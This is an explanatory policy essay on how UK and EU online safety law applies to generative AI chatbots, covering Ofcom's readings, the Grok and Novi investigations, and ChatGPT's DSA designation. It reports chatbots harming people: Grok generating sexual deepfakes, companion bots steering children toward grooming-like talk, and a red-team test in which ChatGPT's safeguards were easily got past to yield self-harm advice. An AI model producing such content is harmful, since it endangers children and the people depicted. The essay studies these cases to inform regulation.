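# Should online platform safety laws cover generative AI chatbots like ChatGPT?

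## What do platform safety laws cover, and which chatbots fall outside them?

Platform safety laws require online services to reduce the harm their users encounter. The best-known examples are the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces, and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). Legislators wrote both mainly with services that carry or find other people's material in mind, such as social networks, video sites and search engines. So a company must assess how likely its users are to encounter illegal or harmful material, reduce that likelihood, and remove illegal posts once it knows about them.

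A generative AI chatbot such as ChatGPT writes a new answer to each message, usually for one reader. Nobody has posted the answer, so there is no post to take down, and by the time anyone could report it, its only reader has read it. AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search* puts the difference in terms of timing: a service can remove content that already exists, but it has to prevent or redirect generated content at the moment of creation. (American law draws a related line, since Section 230, a provision of 1996, shields services from liability only for what others supply.)

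The distinction matters more because many people use chatbots. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that two thirds of adults also use them, and that both children and adults turn to them for companionship.

### The categories in the British Act

The Online Safety Act covers three kinds of service. One is the user-to-user service, which section 3 defines as a service on which a user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. A service meets this definition even if no one actually shares anything, and no matter how small a part of the service such content makes up.

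A search service is one that is, or includes, a search engine. Section 229 of the Act defines a search engine as a service or function that lets a person search more than one website or database, so a shop's own search box does not count.

The remaining category covers services whose providers publish pornographic images, video or audio. Erotic text alone does not bring a service into it. These providers must use highly effective age assurance, meaning a reliable check or estimate of a user's age, to keep children out. A service that fits more than one category must meet the duties of each, according to Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services*.

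User-to-user and search services have much heavier duties under Part 3 of the Act. They must assess the risks from illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, from content that is harmful to children. They must act on those risks and run reporting and complaints systems. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Even when a service belongs to a regulated category, the Part 3 safety duties cover only user-generated content on a user-to-user service and search content on a search service. Under section 55 of the Act, content that a user makes with an automated tool still counts as that user's content. A bot can also count as a user, but only if it interacts with user-generated content and the service's provider does not control it. A chatbot that a company runs on its own site does not qualify, because the company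 controls it.

Section 226 comes closer to describing a chatbot company, because it treats someone who makes an automated tool available on a service as having control over the content the tool generates. But Parliament included that rule to identify the providers of services outside the user-to-user and search categories, and the Act's content duties for those services concern only pornography.

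### How Ofcom has read the definitions

Ofcom first set out its view in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and users of a chatbot platform had made chatbots imitating two dead British children, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Ofcom wrote that a service is user-to-user if people can share a chatbot's output with other users, talk to the chatbot together in a group chat, or build chatbots for others to use. It also wrote that a tool that draws live results from several websites is a search service, and that a tool that can generate pornography needs age checks.

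The letter left open whether the Act covers a plain one-to-one conversation with a chatbot. In November 2025 Mark Bunting, a senior Ofcom official, described the regulator's approach as "case by case". Figueiredo (2025), reporting for the news service MLex, wrote that Ofcom had admitted that chatbots such as ChatGPT sit in a grey area. The next day, according to Westminster Brief's *Online safety*, the chair of the Commons science and technology committee told a minister that the committee had heard conflicting evidence from ministers and Ofcom on whether the Act covers generative AI at all.

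Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), an explainer of 18 December, gave a firmer answer. A chatbot escapes the Act altogether if it

- lets people interact only with the chatbot and with no other users,
- does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds, and
- cannot generate pornographic content.

All of these conditions must hold at once, and few of the big chatbots now meet the second. The law lecturer Cody Rei-Anderson points out in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (2026) that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity have all searched the web for some time. In July 2026 the government said that most chatbots popular with children were already in scope. A minister gave the reasoning behind such a claim in a written answer, reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Internet* page: the Act covers chatbots that let users share content with one another and those that search live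 websites.

Most popular chatbots may be in scope, as ministers say, but a great many of the conversations children have with them are not. Ofcom explained in an update of 3 February 2026 that, even when a chatbot is in scope, the Part 3 duties apply to its output only if users share it with each other or encounter it in or via search results. A private exchange that involves no search falls outside those duties.

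### The same advice by four routes

Suppose a 14-year-old asks how to lose weight quickly and receives instructions for starving herself. Section 61 of the Act classes content that encourages an eating disorder or gives instructions for one as "primary priority content", from which services must protect children most strictly. Such content is usually legal to publish, so the relevant duties are the children's duties, and which of those apply depends on how the advice reached her.

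(a) *A standalone chatbot* neither searches nor lets users share anything with each other, so no duty under the Act applies. The company need not assess the risk, check the user's age or give her a way to complain. The law firm Winston Taylor, in *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), puts the AI companion Replika in this category and compares it to a game in which players never meet one another. Other laws, such as data protection law, still apply to the company but are not aimed at dieting advice.

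(b) *A chatbot that searches the web* is a search service if, for example, it answers a health question with live results from advice sites and patient forums. Ofcom's 2024 letter gave a similar example. The provider must assess the risks to children and use proportionate systems to minimise the chance that they meet harmful content in search results. Digital Policy Alert's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for search services entered into force* lists the measures in Ofcom's code, which took effect in July 2025, including search moderation, content reporting and complaints procedures.

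On Ofcom's reading, a chatbot with a search function is regulated as a whole, but the safety duties cover only the answers that use search. Section 57, in Part 3 of the Act, supports this reading. It defines search results as content presented "by operation of the search engine in response to a search request", which does not describe an answer the model composes from its training alone. Oddly, a user could ask the same question on two days and get much the same reply, but the Act would cover the reply only on the day the software ran a search.

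Commentators disagree about whether the Act covers even the answers a chatbot produces by searching. Rei-Anderson argues that it covers at most what the chatbot finds, and perhaps not even that, because section 57 refers to a request "made by the user" and the chatbot does the searching. Winston Taylor reads the section more broadly, noting that Parliament did not limit search results to copies of third-party material, so a summary in the chatbot's own words can count. Winston Taylor's reading seems better, because section 57 also defines search as search "by any means", including text and speech.

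A harder problem is who controls the search engine. Under section 229, an engine does not count as part of a service if someone else controls it, and a chatbot company may rely on another firm's engine. Winston Taylor treats the point as unresolved. Ofcom could use section 226 to argue that the chatbot company controls the engine. That section describes a search engine's operations as enabling users to make requests and generating the responses, and a chatbot company arguably does both, even if another firm owns the index.

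(c) *A service where users share characters they have made.* Here the advice comes from a character that another user built, such as a "fitness coach". Ofcom said in the 2024 letter that the service is user-to-user and that everything such a character writes is user-generated content. If so, the provider must use proportionate systems designed to prevent children from encountering the advice, including highly effective age assurance. This duty is stronger than the one on search services.

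Rei-Anderson doubts that the character's replies count as user-generated content, which has to be content that another user may encounter. The character is public, but each reply stays inside one private chat. A decent argument for Ofcom's side is that the person who built the coach is a user, and the girl is another user who has encountered what the builder's tool produced. But the company's model generated the words in reply to the girl's prompt, and the builder may never have imagined her question. The character itself, with its name and published description, is plainly user-generated, but it is arguable whether its replies are.

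(d) *A chatbot's reply reposted on social media.* Graham Smith, in *Does the UK Online Safety Act regulate AI?* (2024), says section 55 of the Act puts it "beyond any doubt" that a platform's duties apply to a post made with AI just as if the user had written it. The social network must therefore protect the girl from the post, but the company whose chatbot wrote the advice doesn't take on any duty because a user reposted it.

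### Grok and Novi

Ofcom had to apply these distinctions in January 2026, when people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Grok was available both through an account on the social network X and as a separate service. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January into whether X had done enough to assess and reduce the risk of the images spreading on its platform and to remove them.

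Ofcom did not open an investigation into xAI over the illegal images. Because Grok makes images on request without searching the web, the Act could apply to the standalone service only if users could share the images with other users there, or if the images were pornographic, in which case the duty is to keep children from seeing them. Neither condition gave Ofcom power over the generation of images, and the regulator said it was "currently unable to investigate" the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok in this case. On 6 February it became an offence to create such an intimate image, or request its creation, without the consent of the person shown. A user could therefore commit a crime with standalone Grok even though xAI had no duty under Part 3 to prevent it.

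Ofcom left open whether xAI's age checks met the pornography rules. Those rules do apply to image generators. Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran the "nudification" site Undress.cc, £50,000 for failing to use highly effective age assurance to keep children out. But even a perfect age check would not stop an adult from making a fake nude of a colleague.

The X case remains open but now concentrates on the duties about illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October. Ofcom had found that accounts without verified ages could reach age-gated pornography on X in certain circumstances, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports. After X fixed it, Ofcom set aside the duties to protect children without making findings on them. It has not announced a provisional decision on the rest of the case and aims to publish another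 update before the end of the year.

On 15 January Ofcom also opened an investigation into Novi Ltd, which runs Joi.com, a service offering companion chatbots that play a friend, partner or fictional character. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that the service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK. The concern is that children could access pornographic content. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) cites sections 12 and 36 of the Act, and section 12 sets out the children's safety duties of user-to-user services. Ofcom is therefore treating Joi.com as a site where users encounter each other's content, as in route (c), though it does not explain in its notice which feature makes it one. The investigation was still open in June 2026. If Novi contests it, the case could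 test the reading that Rei-Anderson doubts.

### Is Ofcom's reading too narrow?

Ofcom is probably not reading the UK's Online Safety Act too narrowly when it leaves out private conversations with a chatbot. To bring a conversation that involves no search under Part 3, Ofcom would have to treat the chatbot as another user, and section 55 rules that out for a bot the provider controls. Legal critics have argued in print at least as often that Ofcom reads the Act too broadly. Rei-Anderson thinks that in 2024 Ofcom overstated how far the Act covers user-made characters and search.

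Ofcom may have more room to cover chatbots than it has used. It wrote in the main text of its February update that a chatbot's images are in scope if they "can be shared with other users of the chatbot", but a note to the same update has the narrower wording "shared by users with each other". The difference matters for any chatbot with a share function. Section 55 covers content that another user "may" encounter by means of the service, which on a generous reading could include an answer nobody has shared yet. On a stricter reading, the answer becomes user-generated content only when its owner makes it available. Ofcom appears to hold the stricter view, which is the more natural one, since the generous reading would bring nearly every private chat into scope merely because the chatbot has a share button.

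It is also unclear whether these laws cover chatbots that a social network's provider runs on the network itself. Winston Taylor argues that the output of accounts the provider controls is not user-generated content, whether software or staff write it. If so, X's duties might not cover replies from Grok's account on X. This argument could be answered by saying that a person who prompts Grok for an image is making it with an automated tool, and that section 55 treats the result as the user's own work. If a user reposts the image, it counts as user-generated content in any case.

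It can also be hard to classify a chatbot's output as illegal content, because many offences depend on what the offender intended or knew. Winston Taylor notes that Parliament provided that bot-generated content can amount to an offence, but did not say whose state of mind counts when the bot is an AI model. If nobody has the necessary intent, there may be no illegal content for a service to act on.

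More broadly, Rei-Anderson objects to the word "loophole", which ministers and newspapers have used for the chatbot gap. Parliament designed the Act around the spread of content. For example, companies assessing their risks must consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread through their service, but a chatbot's private answer does not spread. In 2026 ministers gained a power to extend the Act to AI services, but in Rei-Anderson's view, only adding chatbots to the list of regulated services would give chatbot companies duties designed for services that spread content.

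## How far should Britain extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots?

British ministers now accept that every chatbot company should have to deal with illegal content, and in April 2026 Parliament gave them the power to require it. People still disagree about whether the Act should also cover answers that are legal but harmful to children, and features such as simulated friendship, which can harm a child even if no single message looks objectionable.

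### How ministers came to accept the gap

In 2025 the government still held that the Act needed no change, but the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), published that July, argued that it did. This committee of MPs had begun its inquiry after the riots of summer 2024, when false claims about the Southport killer spread online, so it worried mainly about misinformation and much less about children confiding in chatbots. It heard, for instance, that building a system to produce tailored disinformation could cost as little as $400.

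The committee concluded that the Act was "already out of date" on generative AI. It wanted a new law requiring AI companies to assess the risks of different prompts and outputs, explain their safeguards to Ofcom, let users flag bad answers, and keep children away from inappropriate ones. It also wanted permanent labels on AI-generated media.

Ofcom had told the committee that the legal position on chatbots was "not entirely clear", while Baroness Jones, then a technology minister, had said that the Act "does cover generative AI" because it was technology-neutral. Both statements are defensible, since the Act covers AI content that people share but misses much of what a chatbot tells one person in private. The committee nevertheless complained of "contradiction and confusion", and a company could not have known from the two answers whether it had any duties.

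The government and Ofcom resisted new obligations for generative AI in their replies of 17 October 2025, according to MLex's *UK government, online regulator reject call for tougher rules for algorithms* (2025). The government's reason was that the Act already regulated AI-generated content and services, as Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) reports. Wiggin's *Social Media, Misinformation and Harmful Algorithms* notes that ministers pointed instead to the work of Ofcom and the AI Security Institute.

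That position lasted only a few months. By the end of 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, was saying she worried about chatbots that the Act might not cover. On 16 February 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that the government would make all chatbots follow the illegal content duties. Two weeks later Hanson and Levitt (2026) told peers in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Act had "an uneven application to generative AI services" and left some chatbots unregulated. The Act's definitions had not changed since October, so ministers had in effect conceded the committee's point about chatbots. They have not conceded its point about misinformation, most of which is legal, and in May 2026 the committee asked them to revisit its report.

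### What the new power can do

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulations, through a new section 216A. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), which explained the clause when ministers tabled it, says regulations could bring unregulated AI services into the Act. These services could be given duties like those that search and user-to-user services already have for illegal content, including a duty to report child sexual abuse material. The regulations could exempt some kinds of service and cover foreign companies whose chatbots pose a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK. Ofcom could gain matching powers to demand information, write a code of practice and enforce the rules.

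Ministers may use the power only to reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or assist the Act's priority offences, such as terrorism and child sexual abuse. The power is discretionary, and both Houses of Parliament must approve any regulations, so it did not by itself give any chatbot company a new duty on 29 April. In July ministers were still promising to act "swiftly" to close the loophole.

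This purpose fits cases like the illegal images from standalone Grok, but not the starvation advice given to the 14-year-old, because such advice is usually legal.

Even for illegal content, the effect of extending the Act depends on how ministers draft the regulations. They describe the power as a way to bring in services that the Act now misses. But on Ofcom's reading, the Act already covers ChatGPT as a search service, with safety duties only for answers that use search. If the regulations only added the missing services, a small standalone chatbot would have to manage the risk of illegal content in every answer, while ChatGPT would have to do so only in some. Ministers could avoid this by regulating outputs as well as services. The power seems wide enough, because as proposed it let them amend any provision of the Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content, according to Tech Policy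 Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*. They would also need to settle whose intent counts when an AI model writes the words.

It is less clear whether the 2026 Act also makes chatbot companies criminally liable. The Lords had proposed an offence for people who make chatbots that produce certain prohibited content. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* and a later note by Wiggin both describe such an offence as part of the Act. The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a narrower offence aimed at AI models "optimised to create" child sexual abuse material, which would not cover an ordinary chatbot that sometimes produces illegal text. The factsheet deals only with child abuse material, so it does not rule out a wider offence. But ministers mentioned no such offence in July when they set out what they had done about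 illegal chatbot content, so the law firms may be describing the Lords' proposal.

### The plans for children

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has gone beyond illegal content in its plans for under-18s. It published them in two parts under one title, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), with a progress statement in June and a fuller response in July. They contain four measures on chatbots:

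- Companies whose chatbots mainly offer sexual relationships must keep under-18s out.
- General-purpose chatbots stay open to children, but a user must prove that they are an adult before using sexually explicit features.
- Chatbots must impose regular breaks on under-18s. Ministers will decide how long and how frequent with the help of an expert panel.
- Ministers will "consider all options" on harmful mental health advice, including banning children from certain chatbots if other rules prove insufficient.

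Chatbots for business or customer service are exempt. Kendall called Britain the first country to ban sexualised chatbots for under-18s, though Australia has its own rules for companion chatbots.

Section 216A is too narrow for these measures because they cover a good deal of legal material. Ministers apparently intend to use a separate power from the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, also passed in April. They said the first regulations under it would ban social media companies from serving under-16s and reach Parliament by the end of 2026. Further regulations were to follow within a year of the July response, so the chatbot rules may not appear until the summer of 2027. It is now up to Andy Burnham's government to lay them before Parliament.

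The June and July plans are also hard to combine. In June DSIT promised not to put general-purpose chatbots behind an age gate. In July it promised breaks for every child who uses a chatbot, but a company cannot give breaks only to children without some idea of which users are children. It could estimate age from users' behaviour, which DSIT lists as a form of age assurance, or give breaks to everyone who has not proved their age. Either way, the rule would affect adults who do not want explicit features.

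### The case for going further, and the objections

Several campaigners want the law to cover manipulative design and legal but harmful content. They include the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity; the NSPCC, a children's charity; and Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who founded the children's rights group 5Rights.

Consistency is a strong argument for covering harmful content. A social network must protect a child from a post that tells her how to starve herself, and it is hard to see why a company whose own model writes the same instructions should not have the same duty. DSIT played this problem down in July when it wrote that chatbots within the Act must already act on content such as instructions for eating disorders. That is true only of answers that users share or that draw on a search. If ministers close the "loophole" only for illegal content, the Act will still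 not cover such instructions when a model writes them from its training.

The argument about design starts from the fact that a conversation can do harm gradually. Ofcom discusses such risks in its paper *Artificial Intimacy*, and *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), by Children of the Digital Age, gives an example. A child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends may come to depend on it, even if its replies contain no prohibited material. A filter that checks one message at a time would not detect this. The pattern also matters more than any single message in a risk raised by the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child sexual abuse imagery. It told the government that companion chatbots can steer children towards sexual conversations in a way that resembles grooming.

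Lawyers and technology companies reply that rules for hosting other people's content do not suit a service that writes its own. Ministers at least partly agree, and wrote in the UK government memorandum that chatbots work differently from search engines and social networks and need "more tailored duties". But this is an objection to applying the existing duties to chatbots, and it doesn't rule out different ones. A chatbot company can, for example, test how its model responds to a child who asks about suicide and change the model if the answers are dangerous. The committee's 2025 proposals were largely of this kind.

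Critics also complain that the Act is already too prescriptive, and mandatory breaks seem especially open to this criticism. A fixed pause is easy to check, but a child may wait it out or open another chatbot, and a company could comply without making its product any less clingy. The government's own trials provide little evidence here because they tested restrictions on social media, not chatbots. For four weeks, about 300 teenagers had a curfew, a daily limit or no social media apps, or served as a comparison group. Many of those with restrictions reported better sleep and concentration.

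Age checks raise a harder problem because they burden adults, whom the rule is not meant to protect. An adult who proves their age to use explicit features may leave a record connecting their identity with very private conversations, unless the company designs the check to prevent it. DSIT has asked Ofcom to prioritise privacy and data security when it decides which checks are good enough. Ministers found the privacy case persuasive when they decided against age limits on VPNs, which hide a user's location. The industry group techUK and others had raised privacy and civil liberties concerns about such limits. An age check still seems reasonable for explicit features, since the Act already requires one for pornography. Checking everybody so that children can have breaks of unproven value is harder to justify.

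Restrictions can also take something useful away from children. A 15-year-old with dyslexia told the National Youth Agency that she would struggle without her chatbot and think less of herself. In a survey for Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025), 12% of the children who used chatbots said they did so because they had nobody else to speak to. Banning these children from a chatbot that gives bad mental health advice would protect them from the advice but still leave them with nobody to talk to.

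### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Surveys show clearly that children use chatbots, but much less clearly how chatbots affect them. For its November 2026 research, Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. Children of the Digital Age reports that 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. (Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives 81% as the figure for ages 11 to 17 only.) Of the children who used chatbots, 35% did so daily, 53% used them for schoolwork, and 9% used them for company or someone to talk to. Those 9% make up about 7% of all the children surveyed who use the internet, which is a small share but a lot of children nationally.

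The survey measured what children said they did, so it cannot show whether using a chatbot left them worse off. A child who enjoys chatting to a fictional character may count under "company" without being attached to it, and one who asks for advice about self-harm may not count at all. Internet Matters found that 35% of child users said talking to a chatbot was like talking to a friend, rising to 50% among vulnerable children. This suggests that the children most at risk may also be the most attached, but it doesn't show whether the attachment hurts them or helps them cope.

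Ministers have relied heavily on their consultation, which drew 116,211 responses. In the parents' version, 95% of responses favoured restrictions on what chatbots can do, and 74% of the 16- to 21-year-olds who responded agreed. These figures are likely to overstate public support by a wide margin, because most respondents chose to take part, and people who answer a government consultation on children's online safety are likely to be more worried about it than average. The government also ran nationally representative polls. The panel findings, which the research firm Savanta labels separately from the open-link ones, are a better guide to what the public thinks. Neither the panel nor the open-link findings can show how often chatbots cause harm.

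Tests of the products themselves give more direct evidence. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published *Fake Friend*, a test of ChatGPT that DSIT cites. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They also sent 60 prompts repeatedly to the underlying model and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. The test showed that the safeguards of the time were easy to get past, but not how often real children got such answers, because the researchers wrote the prompts to probe for failures. OpenAI has since replaced the model and added parental controls and a system that estimates whether a user is under 18, so the 53% figure is weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves today.

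The test still matters for policy because an outside group had to run it. A company with no duty to assess risks does not have to run such a test or tell anyone the result. Ofcom is now doing its own research on chatbot services, according to its *Transparency notice* (2026).

### Would coverage protect anyone?

Extending the Act would achieve little if the Act itself doesn't work. In October 2026 Ofcom published *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), its first statutory review of the subject. On 3 November Baroness Keeley, who chairs a Lords committee, said a recent Ofcom report, probably this one, showed no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties came into force. She asked four people who had helped to shape the Act, including Baroness Kidron, whether it could still meet its aims. The Communications and Digital Committee's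 *The Online Safety Act* (2026) records their answers.

Sir Jeremy Wright, the former culture secretary whose department produced the original white paper, suggested that a steady level of exposure to harm might not mean the Act has failed, because new harms keep appearing and the Act may be holding them back. He could be right, but comparing children before and after the duties began can't show whether he is. Without a similar group of children whom the Act did not protect, steady exposure could mean either that the Act is offsetting a rise in harm or that it has no effect. Ofcom used this before-and-after design in an earlier study, which compared survey answers from March and April 2025 with answers from November and December, about four months after the duties began.

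Lorna Woods, the law professor who helped devise the Act's "duty of care" approach, thought it too early to judge, since Ofcom's codes arrived late and enforcement has only just begun. By June 2026 Ofcom had opened more than 100 investigations and issued over £4 million in fines. Wright and Woods both acknowledged that they might be biased in the Act's favour, but they criticised how Ofcom has used it. Wright said that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Woods observed that Ofcom's codes concentrate on what the Act expressly mentions, such as taking down illegal content and checking ages.

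Her observation matters for chatbots because, if Ofcom enforces mainly what the text spells out, a broad duty on chatbot companies could produce only a reporting button and an age check. Wright defends broad principles, arguing that a list of dos and don'ts soon goes out of date, and companies that find the Act too prescriptive might agree with him. Ministers could avoid both problems by specifying the result they want and leaving the method open. For example, they could require a company to measure how often its model gives a child instructions for self-harm, and to reduce it.

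Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft bill, said that Ofcom denies that platforms have a duty to look for illegal content proactively. He reads the Act's duty to prevent access as requiring them to do so. Removing a social network post after a complaint at least spares later readers, but a private chatbot answer has no later readers, so regulations for chatbots would have to require prevention explicitly.

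Delay is also a problem. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and its duties to protect children took effect 21 months later. If chatbot regulations came in mid-2027 and Ofcom took as long to write codes for them, the new duties would start in 2029, although Ofcom could move faster by adapting its existing codes.

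## Does EU law reach ChatGPT's conversations or only its searches?

In August 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the DSA, which the Commission enforces, without any change in the law. It did so by classing ChatGPT as a search engine, so the EU now has a problem similar to Britain's with answers that involve no search. The DSA clearly covers ChatGPT's searches. It probably also obliges OpenAI to assess the model that writes up the results, which is the same model that holds the conversations. But the Commission's announcement leaves open whether the designation covers the conversations themselves, and there are good arguments that it does not.

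### How ChatGPT came to count as a search engine

Article 3(j) of the DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter a query on any subject and search "in principle, all websites", or all those in a particular language. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the full definition, which allows results "in any format", so a prose summary can count as well as a list of links.

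The strictest duties apply to search engines that the Commission has designated as very large online search engines (VLOSEs). The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly users of ChatGPT search for the six months to September 2025 and about 159.1 million, three and a half times the threshold, for the six months to March 2026. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August, its first designation of an AI chatbot.

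Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission, and OpenAI in its own transparency reports, had treated ChatGPT as a search engine since 2024 for the lighter duties that apply to search engines of any size. *Recital 119* of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems and models, also gives the example of a chatbot that acts as a search engine by searching all websites and working the results into its answer. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but create no duties. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said that ChatGPT was "like a search engine" because it can send users to a website, but that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok.

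### What OpenAI must do from January 2027

Most of the additional duties are in Articles 34 to 40 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022). They begin four months after the Commission notified OpenAI. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the date as January 2027, but some press reports, including Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gave the end of November.

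OpenAI must first assess the "systemic risks" of its service, meaning risks to society at large. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and people's mental well-being. It must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

If ChatGPT searched the web and gave the 14-year-old dieter instructions for starving herself, OpenAI would have to consider how its design leads to such answers and how they affect children, even if the advice was legal. The DSA requires OpenAI to look for patterns rather than answer for each bad reply, which suits harms that build up slowly.

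OpenAI must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds. The DSA lists options, such as changing its service's design, testing algorithms, verifying ages and offering parental controls, but largely leaves the choice to the company.

An independent auditor checks compliance at least once a year, at OpenAI's expense. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) notes that OpenAI chooses the auditor. But the auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold OpenAI other services on the same matters in the previous year. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, OpenAI has a month to adopt the recommended fixes or justify refusing them.

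The duty to give researchers access to data may be the most useful one. Outside tests such as *Fake Friend* can't show how often real children get harmful answers, but OpenAI is much better placed to know. Under Article 40, researchers at research organisations who are independent of commercial interests can apply to Ireland's media regulator for access to such data. OpenAI may ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but the regulator decides. Other researchers, including those at charities, can get only data that is already public on the service, which is little help in studying private chats.

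OpenAI must also publish a searchable record of the advertisements it shows, including who paid for them and which groups they targeted. It announced only weeks before the designation that it would allow advertising in ChatGPT across Europe. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DSA.

### Where does the search engine end?

*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites a 2025 figure that ChatGPT used search for 46% of queries. If that is still roughly right, reading these duties to cover only search would leave out about half of what people ask ChatGPT.

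*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, illustrates the narrow reading with a local election. A request for the candidates' names should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not, even though misinformation could do more damage there. According to Figueiredo, a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament had already asked the Commission whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps.

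The Commission has said publicly that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, a description consistent with both the broad and narrow readings. It designated ChatGPT, not "ChatGPT search", and Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the decision does not appear to separate the functions. They compare it with the designation of Snapchat, which covers the app's social networking component and not its messaging service. But the comparison seems to support the narrow reading, that only searches are covered, at least as much, since it shows that an app can be designated only in part.

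The EU's General Court took a similar view of hybrid services in 2025, when it rejected a challenge by the online fashion shop Zalando. The court treated Zalando as a platform for goods that other sellers offered through it, but not for its own stock. An answer that ChatGPT composes from its training seems similar to Zalando's own stock.

Vermeulen and Lemoine have a better argument for wider coverage. Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", and they think the chat function may be one of these. Chat and search are hard to separate. The user types into a single box, the model decides whether to search, and earlier messages can affect what it searches for and how it presents the results.

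However, "related systems" most naturally means the components that make a search engine work. Article 34 also mentions recommender systems, content moderation and the selection of advertisements, none of which is a separate product. If sharing a model or an app were enough to make a product a related system, designating one service could extend the rules to many of a company's other products, however few people used them, and this would greatly weaken the 45 million-user threshold. A private answer is also hard to describe as "dissemination" of illegal content, though the DSA's wording on minors and mental well-being doesn't require dissemination.

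The most plausible reading falls between these positions. The model writes the search answers, so it is a related system if anything is, and OpenAI should have to assess how it was trained, when it searches and how it responds to children. Retraining it to stop giving starvation advice in search answers would probably improve its other answers too. But a feature that serves only conversation, such as a voice designed to sound affectionate, could stay outside the assessment. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue, as a similar fallback, that even if chat is not a related system, Article 34 allows scrutiny of how the model's design affects the information people get.

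Lorente and Gardhouse stretch the definition too far in arguing that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it answers from its training. They reason that it retrieves knowledge stored in the model much as Google retrieves pages from an index. But Article 3(j) requires a search of websites, and a model that answers from its training isn't searching any, even if it learned from them. The AI Act's recital on chatbots likewise describes one that performs searches.

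Lorente and Gardhouse have a stronger argument about custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and can publish for others. Any registered user can find a public one, so they conclude that this part of ChatGPT is an online platform, the DSA's category for services that spread users' content to the public. Article 28 would then require OpenAI to protect minors who use custom GPTs, a duty that search engines don't have. The DSA's strictest tier would apply only if custom GPTs had at least 45 million users, and the number of users is unknown.

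Stan sees a danger in calling a chatbot a platform. Platform law protects companies from liability for what users upload, so the label might imply that the chatbot's output is someone else's content. The danger is probably smaller than Stan suggests, because the DSA's liability protection for hosting covers information that a user provided, and Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge that the model's output does not meet that test. OpenAI could be a platform for the instructions a user publishes without being protected from liability for what its model writes.

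Outsiders may wait a long time to learn which parts of ChatGPT OpenAI treats as covered by EU law. Companies can withhold their risk assessments until three months after they receive the audit report, and OpenAI's first audit may not finish until early 2028.

### Do the objections from industry hold up?

OpenAI has in practice accepted ChatGPT's classification as a search engine, since it files transparency reports on that basis and publishes the user figures that led to the designation. Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations in court, but OpenAI does not appear to have done so. However, OpenAI counts only users of ChatGPT search, which is consistent with the narrower view that the DSA covers ChatGPT's searches but not its other conversations.

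Only some ChatGPT users use search, but they are enough on their own to pass the threshold for designation easily. The fact that others don't use search also leaves open which of OpenAI's systems Article 34 covers. Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user, because the model itself determines when to search and so any user may end up using it. The Zalando ruling gives them some support. The court let the Commission count all of the shop's visitors because Zalando could not show which of them had seen other sellers' goods. But OpenAI evidently has some way of counting search users separately.

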